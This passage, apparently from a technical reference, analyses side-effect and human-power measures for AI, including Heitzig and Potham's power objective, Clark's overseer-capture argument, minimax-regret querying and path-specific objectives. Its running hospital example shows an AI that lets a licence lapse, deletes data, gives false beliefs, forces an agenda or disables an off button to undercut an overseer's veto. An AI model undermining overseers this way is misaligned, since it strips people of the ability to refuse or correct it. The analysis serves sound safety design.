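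We can apply the same remedy to the hospital, again using this reference's own numbers. Suppose the project manager can set up the new system in four ways if it goes live, which gives him 2 bits, but has no say over the old one. His expected empowerment is 2 bits times the probability that the new system goes live. The administrator's is 1 bit as long as her refusal works, because the estimator tries both of her answers equally often.

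| Move | Project manager | Administrator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.09 | 1 | 1.09 |
| Delete | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Bundle without the lapse | 1.46 | 1 | 2.46 |
| Lapse | 1.76 | 1 | 2.76 |

An AI that served only the project manager would choose Delete. An AI that also counts the administrator's empowerment prefers building a better system honestly to Delete, but it prefers Lapse to both.

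## Counting the goals a human can reach: power as an objective

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that an AI can raise a person's empowerment without helping her attain anything she might want. One of them, Jobst Heitzig, had already helped to develop a measure that counts attainable goals instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out the measure and ways to compute it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of it from axioms. Heitzig and Potham make the measure the AI's whole objective, rather than a penalty subtracted from some other reward, so the AI's only task is to increase the power of the people around it.

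The measure ranks Draft, Lapse and Delete correctly in the hospital example. But an AI can offset the loss from Delete by offering a choice of screen colours, even if it offers that choice to people other than the administrator.

### From one goal to a number of bits

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the old records system is running. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates her chance of attaining it from the current state s. If s already belongs to g, the chance is 1. Otherwise it is

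C(s, g) = γₕ · expected value of C(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor just below 1. If everything ends with the goal unattained, C is 0. So C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced a little for every step it takes.

The expected value depends on how she would behave, mistakes included, if g were her goal. It also depends on how other people would behave, averaged over the goals they might have, and on what the AI will do. Records that only the AI can restore therefore count as out of reach if it won't restore them for her. Under relative reachability and AUP, they would still count as within reach. The AI doesn't need to know which goal she has, because it does the calculation for every goal.

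Her individual power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

with the sum running over her possible goals and ζ normally set to 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Because of the square, an even chance counts only a quarter as much as a certainty. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while four goals with an even chance each give none.

Heitzig and Potham show which axioms force this form. Four of them together imply that power depends on a sum, over goals, of some function of C. These four require that only the chances matter and not which goals they belong to (neutrality), that a better chance always means more power, that goals with unchanged chances don't affect a comparison, and that unreachable goals add nothing. The fifth requires that power increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which makes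 the function curve upwards. The sixth requires that delaying all goals equally never change which of two situations gives more power, which leaves only C raised to some exponent ζ above 1. The seventh, additivity, concerns a world made of two parts that don't affect each other. If each goal combines a goal for one part with a goal for the other, power in the whole must be the sum of power in the parts, so power must be a logarithm of the sum over goals.

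Several formulas for C satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham describe their choice of the simplest as pragmatic. They argue for ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. A person who can pick any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and one who gets a random outcome whatever she does has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. The second figure is the negative of the first only if ζ is 2.

### Adding up people and moments

The next step combines everyone's power at one moment:

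P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

The sum now runs over people. Each person's term shrinks as her power grows, so the sum measures how disempowered people are, and P rises as the sum falls. The number ξ sets how much inequality matters. The exponential form follows if someone with unlimited power adds nothing to the sum, if equal delays don't change any comparison, and if moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raises P. The last condition can be replaced by the requirement that some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to an equally powerful one.

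Long-term power combines the moments still to come, with a discount γᵣ and an average over what might happen:

L(s) = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣᵘ · 2^(−η·P) )^ρ ]

Here u counts steps into the future. The axioms for time allow three forms, one of which is a plain discounted sum of P. Heitzig and Potham choose the form with η above 0 because it discourages an AI from making people powerful in some periods and weak in others. They similarly choose ρ above 0 to discourage gambles.

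The AI then picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β·Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects to follow from that action. With β = 5, it is 32 times as likely to pick an action whose Q is one bit higher. Heitzig and Potham don't have the AI fully maximize Q because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximization might ruin those.

### Menus, confirmations and off buttons

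Several of the 2026 paper's propositions are relevant to approval. All are derived in toy models with one human, who is either perfectly rational or errs in a simple, known way.

Under this measure, a long menu can reduce power, because people pick the wrong item more often from a longer list. The best length is about (e^βₕ − 1)/(ζ − 1), where βₕ is how reliably the person chooses. With βₕ = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six items. An AI that maximized channel capacity would instead offer as many options as it could. The shorter menu helps an overseer, who can't make much use of forty versions of a proposal.

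The AI may also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time. The AI acts only after k identical orders in a row, and starts again if one differs. With a discount of 0.99, this reference's calculation from Heitzig and Potham's formula puts her discounted chance of getting what she wants at 0.891 with one order, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three. Two orders are best, and they cut the chance of a wrong result from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. The 2025 paper gave three as the best number, using a formula that left out the delay in the first round. Both answers, two and three, assume an AI that cares only about the person's power at that moment.

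Confirmation catches slips, but approval after Lapse is deliberate, so the administrator would simply approve twice.

The AI also has a reason to make binding commitments. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person has two buttons and wants the AI to do one of two tasks. If the AI labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, a fully rational person can get either task, which gives her 1 bit. If the buttons trigger different tasks but are unlabelled, she presses at random and has −1 bit, less than the 0 bits she'd have if the AI did one of the tasks without asking. The 2026 paper proves more generally that if the human is perfectly rational and the AI maximizes fully, the AI never loses by committing at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the human can then plan around it. The commitment helps the administrator only as far as the policy is good. If the AI's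 best plan includes letting the licence lapse, this result gives it a reason to tell her so in advance, but not to renew the licence.

The proposition about off buttons is less reassuring because, for most parameter values, the AI disables the button that would destroy it. The AI can enable or disable both this button and a pause button. A person has y bits of power with the AI's help and x bits without it. Each working button adds a choice, worth one bit, but destroying the AI ends its help permanently. The AI leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to use it or depend too heavily on the AI. In an example with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows pausing if the chance that the person pauses it at any step is below about 1 in 11 and the chance that she would destroy it isn't negligible.

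That threshold looks too generous. The proof uses −y^(−ξη) as the value of a state with y bits, but y is already in bits, so the paper's definitions give −2^(−ξηy). When ξ and η are both 1, the threshold is near 1 in 1,000 by this reference's calculation. The general conclusion still holds, but the AI's tolerance for being paused falls much faster than the proof implies as people come to depend on it.

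An appendix to the 2026 paper describes a partial remedy, which is about as close as either paper comes to protecting a fallback. Designers can make the AI assume that at every step it may break down or start minimizing human power. This gives the AI a reason to keep people able to manage without it. For a hospital AI, that would include keeping the old records system in a state that staff could use on their own.

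Heitzig and Potham concede several other side effects without analysing them formally. An AI that tells people about its research might still gain more power than they do, because only it understands some of the findings. It might shift power from some people to others, or from one period to another. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when true beliefs would leave them with less power. In the hospital, for example, each department might refuse to adopt a better system unless it expects the others to adopt it too. The AI could falsely tell each department that the rest have already agreed, and everyone might then attain more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts, but they also say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total power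 as measured.

The 2025 paper adds one experiment. A robot and a simulated human share a small gridworld in which a locked door separates the human from the square she wants to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The experiment shows that a learning agent can find a useful sequence of actions from this objective alone. It doesn't test the propositions about menus, confirmation or buttons. It also involves no conflict, since the robot gains nothing by keeping the door shut and there is no second person who could lose power.

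### Four goals at the hospital

In this reference's illustration, the administrator has four possible goals, which combine the old or new system with keeping or spending the hospital's money. With no preparation, she can reach any of them with certainty, so she has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of power. The table's last column adds a choice between two screen colours, which the AI can offer for free on either system.

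| Move | Goals she can attain | Power in bits | Power with a colour choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) or Draft | All four | 2 | 3 |
| Freeze | All four, the old system one step later | 1.99 | 2.99 |
| Lapse or Bundle | Three: she can't have the old system and keep the money | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| Delete | Two, both with the new system | 1 | 2 |

Apart from the colours, this is a good result. Draft gets no penalty, Freeze almost none, and Lapse a much smaller one than Delete. With AUP, designers had to add a goal that combined the old system with the unspent money. Here that goal is included automatically, as long as the AI's description of the hospital includes the money and every state counts as a possible goal. The honest alternative to Bundle, which renews the licence, keeps the full 2 bits.

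The measure still doesn't reflect how much she minds a loss. If reinstating the licence cost 1 instead of 5, she would still refuse, because the old system would be worth 9 to her. Yet she would lose the same goal and the same 0.42 bits of power. Describing the money in finer detail would distinguish the two fees, but only by how many budgets each one rules out.

### A free choice of screen colour

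With the colour choice, Delete leaves her with 2 bits, the same as before the AI acted, and Lapse leaves her with 2.58 bits.

Additivity makes this unavoidable. The colour of the screen has no effect on which system runs or what it costs, so it is a separate part of the world in the axiom's sense. Each goal now combines a system, a budget and a colour, and the chances multiply. The sum inside the logarithm splits into two factors:

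Σ (C₁ · C₂)² = Σ C₁² · Σ C₂²

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a free choice between two colours adds exactly 1 bit whatever else has happened, and enough such choices can make up for any finite loss. Replacing the logarithm with another function wouldn't help because, under neutrality, four goals that the human can reach with certainty count the same whether they are the original four or the four combinations of two budgets and two colours.

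An AI that only maximizes her power has no reason to delete anything in this example, since offering colours and keeping the licence together give 3 bits. But it goes wrong if the programmer can only renew the licence or add the colour choice, not both. Renewing gives 2 bits and adding the colours gives 2.58, so the AI lets the licence lapse.

The problem is worse for an AI with a task of its own. Heitzig and Potham suggest that power could constrain an AI that assists someone, for instance by limiting it to actions that don't reduce people's long-term power. An AI whose goal is to get the new system live could then delete the old data, add the colours and still meet the constraint.

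The limit on menus does little to prevent this. At the reliability used above, a single menu of sixteen versions of a system gives her less power than a menu of six. But the AI can ask about colour separately, and by this reference's arithmetic each separate two-answer question adds another 0.63 bits.

Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list of goals is open to manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their suggestions is to treat every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. The same problem then arises in the AI's model of the world, because if the model includes screen colours, the measure counts states that differ only in screen colour as separate goals.

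Their suggestion of weighting goals works better. The AI would replace the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely people are to have each goal, and would learn the weights over time. Suppose it learns to put 98 percent of the weight on goals that don't mention colour and 1 percent on wanting each of the two colours. A screen that is always blue already satisfies goals with 99 percent of the weight. Additivity still holds, but the colour choice adds only about 0.01 bits, which can't make up for the 0.42 bits lost in Lapse.

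Learning the weights from the administrator's behaviour is a problem because the AI also influences that behaviour. After a few lapses, she will have approved several new systems, and the AI may conclude that she likes new systems. If it puts 90 percent of the weight on the two goals with the new system, Lapse reduces her measured power by 0.07 bits and Delete by 0.15, compared with 0.42 and 1 under equal weights. To avoid this, the AI would have to learn only from decisions she made while her original fallback was intact. Heitzig and Potham also point out that learned weights make the AI more like an ordinary assistant that tries to infer what people want, which they had set out to avoid.

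A floor on one option is simpler. Designers could require that, until she answers, her chance of having the old system running with the money unspent stays above 0.95. That chance is 1 after Draft and 0.99 after Freeze, but 0 after Lapse and Delete, regardless of the number of colours. Someone has to name the option, so the measure no longer treats all goals alike. For a single pending approval, though, naming it is fairly easy, because the option is whatever she would have got by refusing before the AI began. The description has to cover everything she could lose by refusing. A floor can also become impossible to meet, for instance if the supplier goes bankrupt. Heitzig and Potham raise the same problem with constraints on total power.

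### Setting her loss against other people's gains

So far the calculation has included only the administrator. But the AI's objective adds up everyone's power, so gains to her colleagues can outweigh a loss to her.

If ξ = 1, the value that Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, and she and her colleagues all start with 2 bits, each person contributes 2⁻², or 0.25, to the sum the AI tries to reduce. Delete takes her to 1 bit and raises her term to 0.5. A colleague who gains one bit from a new choice of screen colour lowers his term to 0.125. Two such colleagues offset Delete exactly, and a third brings the sum below its starting value. One is more than enough to offset Lapse.

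Heitzig and Potham built in some protection against this. If everyone affected starts with 1 bit, no gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people can justify taking someone's last bit. With ξ = 1, that protects against gains to one other person, but gains to two can justify it if each of them rises above 2 bits.

It also covers only a person's last bit, and an overseer usually has more than that. Her veto is a form of power that most of her colleagues lack. Because moving power from the strong to the weak always raises P, the measure can reward an AI for weakening her. If she has 3 bits and a nurse has 1, moving one bit from her to the nurse lowers the sum from 0.625 to 0.5, which raises P.

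The administrator's freedom to choose can even count against her colleagues. Consider a nurse who has no say in which system runs, when that is the only question. The AI calculates the nurse's chances by averaging over the goals the administrator might have, so each system has an even chance and the nurse has log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit. After Delete, the new system is certain and the nurse has 0 bits. The administrator falls from 1 bit to 0, but the sum of their terms drops from 2.5 to 2, so Delete raises total power. This happens because the measure rewards reliable outcomes and counts another person's decision as chance, like a coin toss. The 2026 axioms also count the present state as a goal, which softens the effect, so it takes two nurses instead of one to outweigh the administrator's loss. All the figures in these examples are this reference's own.

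### A few overseers among billions

In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that aim at human welfare. Such an AI can't achieve its goal by getting rid of humanity, but it can gain from making its overseers less likely to intervene. Clark distinguishes two ways this can happen. In trust, overseers keep their full power and an accurate view of the AI, and decide that they needn't step in. In capture, the AI has degraded their information, options or coordination, so they still have a veto but can't use it effectively. Draft falls under trust and Lapse under capture.

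Clark then asks how much capture costs an AI whose goal is the sum of everyone's welfare. The loss falls on the captured overseers, so as a share of the total it is at most μρ. Here ρ is the overseers' share of the population, and μ is the fraction of an overseer's own welfare that capture destroys. Let N be the share of its goal that the AI gains from capture, after subtracting the costs and the risk of being caught. The welfare goal deters capture only if

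N ≤ μρ

Since μ can't exceed 1 on the accounts of welfare that Clark considers, ρ must be at least N. Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers, counting the staff of every frontier laboratory and its regulators, in a population of 8.1 billion. That makes ρ about 2.5 in a million. If capture gained the AI even a thousandth of its goal, about 400 times as many people would need to hold the veto.

This reference's illustration applies the same formula on a small scale. The hospital AI's goal is the total welfare of 1,000 people, each at 10, and Lapse lowers the administrator's welfare by 3. The total falls from 10,000 to 9,997, or by 0.03 percent. If avoiding her refusal is worth more than that to the AI, it does better by choosing Lapse.

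These numbers illustrate the argument and don't estimate how likely capture is. The 20,000 is an assumption, and Clark declines to estimate N, which may be zero or negative if influencing overseers takes many resources or is easy to detect. The result also depends on assuming that the most the AI could achieve equals everyone's total welfare. If a modest system could add only a little to that total, the overseers' loss would weigh more heavily against it.

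Clark acknowledges that the result applies only to goals that add up welfare in this way. A goal that prioritizes the worst-off could penalize the AI heavily for capturing even one overseer. Heitzig and Potham's measure concerns power instead of welfare, but its aversion to inequality similarly prioritizes people with the least power, so it might seem to avoid the problem.

With ξ = 1, the formula above doesn't protect the overseer's power. If 10,000 people have 2 bits each, taking away all of the overseer's power adds 0.75 to a sum of 2,500, and a gain of 0.0005 bits for each of the others offsets that. Designers could raise ξ to about 33, which would protect one person's last bit from being traded for gains to 8.1 billion others who have 1 bit each.

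But such a high value of ξ protects the administrator only if she would end up among the least powerful. Suppose Lapse takes her from 2 bits to 1.58 while a nurse has 1. With ξ = 33, the nurse's term is so much larger than the administrator's that a gain of a millionth of a bit for the nurse outweighs the administrator's entire loss. More inequality aversion makes Delete harder to justify if it leaves the administrator with no power, but makes Lapse easier to justify as long as she still has more power than her staff.

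Another solution Clark offers is to count the loss to everyone the overseers protect. If people have an interest in not being subject to a power that nobody can hold to account, then capture harms the whole population, and the small number of overseers no longer matters. Heitzig and Potham's measure has no term for this interest, so it registers the loss only if the loss prevents other people from attaining their own goals. As the nurse's case shows, it may even register a gain.

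Clark also considers treating the overseer's autonomy as a constraint that the AI may not violate, however much others gain. At the hospital, the floor on the administrator's option would do this if it applied to her separately rather than to a total.

The remaining protection depends on what the AI believes about its own mistakes. If it expects its overseers to catch errors that would otherwise damage its goal, then capturing them would harm that goal by an amount that doesn't shrink with their share of the population. Clark notes that this protection weakens as the AI becomes more competent and expects fewer corrections. It also does little for the administrator if the AI treats her refusal as an obstacle rather than a correction.

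## Asking before preparing, and removing the motive to influence the answer

Every measure so far quantifies what the overseer loses when the AI's preparation makes refusing worse for her. Two other proposals avoid measuring this loss. The first lets the AI change only what it knows it is allowed to change and requires it to ask before changing anything else. The second lets the AI prepare as it likes, but its designers calculate its reward as if the preparation had not affected the overseer's answer.

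### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The AI may change free features but must never change locked ones. If it doesn't know whether the user minds a change to a feature, that feature is unknown, and the AI treats it as locked until she says otherwise. The AI rules out every plan that passes through a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, however high the plan's reward, and chooses the plan with the highest reward from the rest.

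On the first day of the hospital project, the licence is an unknown feature, so the AI can't cancel the renewal without asking. It also can't take over renewals and then neglect them, because the rule compares the licence with its starting value regardless of who or what changed it. The stepwise inaction baseline misses this neglect.

The drawback is that an AI following the rule literally would have to stop the administrator from retiring the old system herself, which is the kind of interference that appeared in the sushi experiment. The problem doesn't arise in Zhang and colleagues' test worlds, where only the robot changes anything.

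The rule protects her mainly through its timing. The AI has to ask her about letting the licence lapse while she can still get 10 by refusing the new system. She says no, since she would lose 5 from the lapse and gain nothing, so the licence is still valid when the AI proposes the new system. The confirmation requests in Heitzig and Potham's work come after the preparation, too late to prevent the damage.

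### Choosing what to ask

Asking about every unknown feature would exhaust the user, so Zhang and colleagues first discard questions whose answers couldn't change the robot's plan. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch, and the quickest route crosses a clean carpet. If the robot isn't allowed to dirty the carpet, it would move one of two boxes and open a door. If it isn't allowed to move the boxes either, it would walk around them. A third box and another door are out of the way, so the robot would leave them alone whatever the user said, and it never asks about them.

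The algorithm finds the relevant features by first computing the best plan with nothing locked. It then locks the features that this plan changes and computes the next best plan, repeating until no new features turn up. The example has four relevant features and therefore 16 combinations, of which the algorithm can skip 11.

Suppose the robot can ask only one question, about k features. It picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most that asking a different question could have improved its plan under any possible set of permissions.

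In this reference's hospital example, suppose the AI expects a reward of 9 from letting the licence lapse, 5 from pausing the old system for a test, and 3.6 from building a test copy, which needs no permission. It may ask about one feature. If it asks about the licence, the worst case is that only the pause was allowed, and it has missed 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. If it asks about the pause, the worst case is that only the lapse was allowed, and it has missed 9 − 3.6 = 5.4. So it asks about the licence. When each plan changes a single feature, an AI using this method always asks about the change that would gain it the most. This helps the overseer, because a change that would force her answer is likely to bring the AI a high reward.

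Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places, using 1,500 layouts. The robot could ask one question, about k carpets, before it moved. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search in every case and needed less computing as k grew. A greedy heuristic, which builds up the question plan by plan, often did as well for small k but did worse for larger k, until k approached ten and all the methods found good questions. The algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. The researchers scored each question by its worst case, so they did not need real users to answer any.

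### What the questions cost

The number of plans to compute can double with each relevant feature, so ten features may require 1,024 plans and thirty about a billion. Designers can use approximations instead. A poor approximation makes the AI's questions less useful but is still safe in one respect, because every feature the AI hasn't asked about stays locked. Sometimes no plan is acceptable without permission, for instance if the supplier stops selling the licence. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) introduces a method for such cases. The AI keeps asking until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and the method aims to minimize the average number of questions.

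A feature that nobody listed gets no protection. If the AI's description of the hospital leaves out the licence, the AI can neither lock it nor ask about it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) covers agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. One remedy it describes is learning from user feedback. Feedback that arrives only after the licence has lapsed can help with the next approval, but the lapse may already have determined the outcome of the current one.

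Asking about each listed feature separately can miss problems that arise when several change together. Suppose the old system has two backup servers and the administrator needs only one. If the AI asked about each server separately, she could truthfully say that it may remove that server, and an AI that treated the answers as independent would remove both. Zhang and colleagues allow for conditional permissions, such as leaving interior doors open only while the exterior doors are closed, but this creates many more possible questions.

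They also allow "revertible" features, which the AI may change as long as it restores them by the end of the task. This would be a bad rule for a licence, because the AI could wait until after the approval to reinstate it, as in the earlier example of offsetting. The AI has to reinstate the licence before she answers.

An AI can also use agenda-forcing to influence the answer to its question. Suppose staff assignments are a free feature. The AI moves the clerks who handle renewals to other work, then asks whether it may let the licence lapse. Keeping the licence now costs the administrator 4 in temporary staff, so she gets 6 if she says no and stays with the old system, and 7 if she says yes and accepts the new one. She permits the lapse, although she had 10 before the AI changed the staff assignments. The robot in the experiments couldn't do this because it had to ask before it took any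 physical action. In the hospital, the rule would have to require that order, which becomes hard to keep when a long project needs several rounds of questions.

### Holding her answer fixed

Asking controls what the AI may do, while Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to change what it has reason to do. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. An overseer's answer is delicate because nobody can write down in advance which answer she ought to give, and the AI has many ways to influence it.

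Their method uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for the AI's decision, a node for its reward, or utility, and nodes for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results. The lecturer wants to improve the results, and therefore has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control illness because the decision can't influence it.

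*Agent Incentives* (2021), a later paper on the same framework, uses the term "instrumental control incentive". According to the paper, a graph allows such an incentive for a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. For Lapse, the chain runs from the AI's decision to the licence, then to the administrator's answer, and then to the AI's reward.

Farquhar and colleagues cut this chain in the calculation, although it still exists in the hospital. The AI values an action a as

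value(a) = expected reward if the AI takes action a and Z is what it would have been under a default action

where Z is the delicate part of the world. They call the resulting objective path-specific because it counts only the effects that reach the reward along permitted paths.

In this reference's example, the administrator approves with a probability of 0.3 if the AI just asks, and the AI earns 10 when the hospital goes live. Lapse raises the probability to 0.9. Draft leaves it at 0.3 but makes the switchover smoother, so the AI earns 12 when the hospital goes live. With a much better system, the AI earns 14, and the administrator approves with a probability of 0.7 if the licence is valid and 0.95 if it isn't.

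| Move | Ordinary value | Value with her answer held fixed | Value with her fallback held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Draft | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Lapse | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Delete | 10.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Bundle | 13.3 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Bundle without the lapse | 9.8 | 4.2 | 9.8 |

In the third column, Z is her answer, so the AI always calculates with a probability of 0.3. Draft then still earns more than just asking, but Lapse does not.

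However, Delete keeps its full value, because once the old data are gone, the new system goes live even if she says no, and the AI's reward no longer depends on her answer. Reachability and empowerment measures have the opposite weakness, since their basic versions detect Delete but not Lapse.

Holding her answer fixed also removes much of the reward for honest persuasion. The value of building a much better system falls from 9.8 to 4.2, because the AI gets no credit for making her more likely to approve. If going live earned a flat 10 however good the system was, the AI would gain nothing from either Draft or the better system. If her natural approval probability were 0.05, the AI would gain only 0.1 from Draft.

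Designers could instead cut a different path, as in the last column, where Z is the old system's licence and data. The AI calculates as if these were intact but still counts the effect of a better proposal on her answer. Lapse and Delete both lose their advantage, and the honest alternative keeps its full 9.8. But designers have to list everything that belongs to her fallback, and the AI can again gain by deceiving her, since a false belief about the new system changes her answer without changing the licence or the data.

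### Influence without a motive

Bundle and the honest alternative have equal values in both right-hand columns. The AI therefore has no reason to prefer letting the licence lapse or keeping it valid, and a trivial difference can decide which it does. If maintaining the licence reduces the AI's reward by 0.1, the AI lets it lapse, and the administrator loses as much as if the AI had done so to force her answer.

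Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which is a tendency to gain utility by influencing something, from an impact incentive, which covers any influence, including side effects. A path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive but leaves side effects unchanged, whereas an impact measure penalizes the effect regardless of motive.

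Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Hospital data are fairly stable, since they seldom disappear on their own, but a licence isn't, because it expires unless someone renews it.

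Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. It simulates a service that recommends articles to ten types of users, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in preferences, without meaningfully reducing the recommendations' accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

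In the first, simpler experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way and earns 1. The researchers then made this agent act at random 10 percent of the time. If it pushed the person into the river by accident, it then took the short path.

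Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of adaptation desirable in many cases, but an overseer may not. If the licence lapses by accident, the AI estimates her natural answer from the new situation, in which she approves with a probability of 0.9, and so it has good reason to ask her that same day. Designers could prevent this by fixing the estimate of her answer before the project starts.

### What designers have to know

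Designers need an estimate of the natural answer in any case. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freezing that state at its present value. For the administrator, these might be a simulation in which the AI only asks, her approval rate for unprepared requests, and a provisional answer that she gives on the first day. The provisional answer is the easiest to obtain, but if it is a firm no, the AI uses an approval probability of zero in its calculation and gains nothing from Draft.

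The method also requires a causal graph of the hospital, and someone has to decide which parts of it are delicate. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Designers can calculate them in a simulator, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), show how a learning system can go wrong here. In their example, a mobile game matches new players against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The players come to overrate the mace and also start learning to use it. The designers tell the AI to predict purchases as if the players' opinion of the mace had not changed. But the AI has never seen players who learned to use the mace without overrating it, so the theory that skill alone makes people buy fits its data equally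 well. If the AI adopts that theory, it keeps promoting the mace.

The hospital AI could make a similar mistake if staff always began training on the new system when the licence lapsed. It might attribute the extra reward to the training and keep causing lapses even with her answer held fixed. Researchers who had developed the framework agreed that an AI without a control incentive may still influence something as a side effect, and they renamed the term "instrumental control incentive" to mark the difference. Armstrong and Gorman's point is more serious, because an AI that makes this mistake behaves just as if it still had the motive.

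There is little evidence for the method so far. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested it on one tiny decision problem and one simulated recommender, neither of which involved an overseer who could refuse. Carey's thesis is purely theoretical, and there appear to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 with current AI agents.

### Adding a penalty or a lock

An impact penalty could supply the missing reason to avoid accidents. It would also have an easier job than before, because it would only have to outweigh small conveniences. In this reference's example, suppose again that a valid licence costs the AI 0.1 to maintain. Under the ordinary objective, cancelling the renewal gains it 6.1, while under either path-specific objective it gains only 0.1. Draft gains 0.6 under all of them. Using the AUP penalties calculated earlier for three and four auxiliary goals, these are the weights λ that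 would be needed:

| Auxiliary goals | Blocks Lapse, ordinary objective | Blocks Lapse, path-specific objective | Also blocks Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Above 366 | Above 6 | Above 9 |
| Four, including the old system with the money unspent | Above 44 | Above 0.7 | Above 12 |

With the ordinary objective, any weight high enough to block Lapse also blocks Draft. With a path-specific objective, a range of weights blocks Lapse without blocking Draft, even for the three badly chosen goals. For the four better goals, designers who aimed for a weight of about 3 could be off by a factor of four in either direction and still be within that range.

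The combination therefore solves most of the problem when the AI cancels a renewal. It doesn't help when the AI merely fails to renew under the stepwise baseline, because that baseline never penalizes inaction. A penalty also gives the AI a motive again, since it now gains by keeping the fallback as it was. With a starting-state baseline, this would again lead the AI to interfere.

For a single approval, a lock like Zhang and colleagues' looks better than a penalty. Designers would lock the licence and the data until the administrator answers, leave her free to change them, and give the AI a path-specific objective that holds her answer fixed. The lock covers neglect and Delete, and it needs no weight. The objective covers deliberate pressure through things nobody thought to lock, such as the clerks' assignments, because the AI gains nothing from a yes obtained this way. Neither would prevent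 accidental damage to an unlocked part of her fallback, or pressure that the AI's causal model misclassifies.
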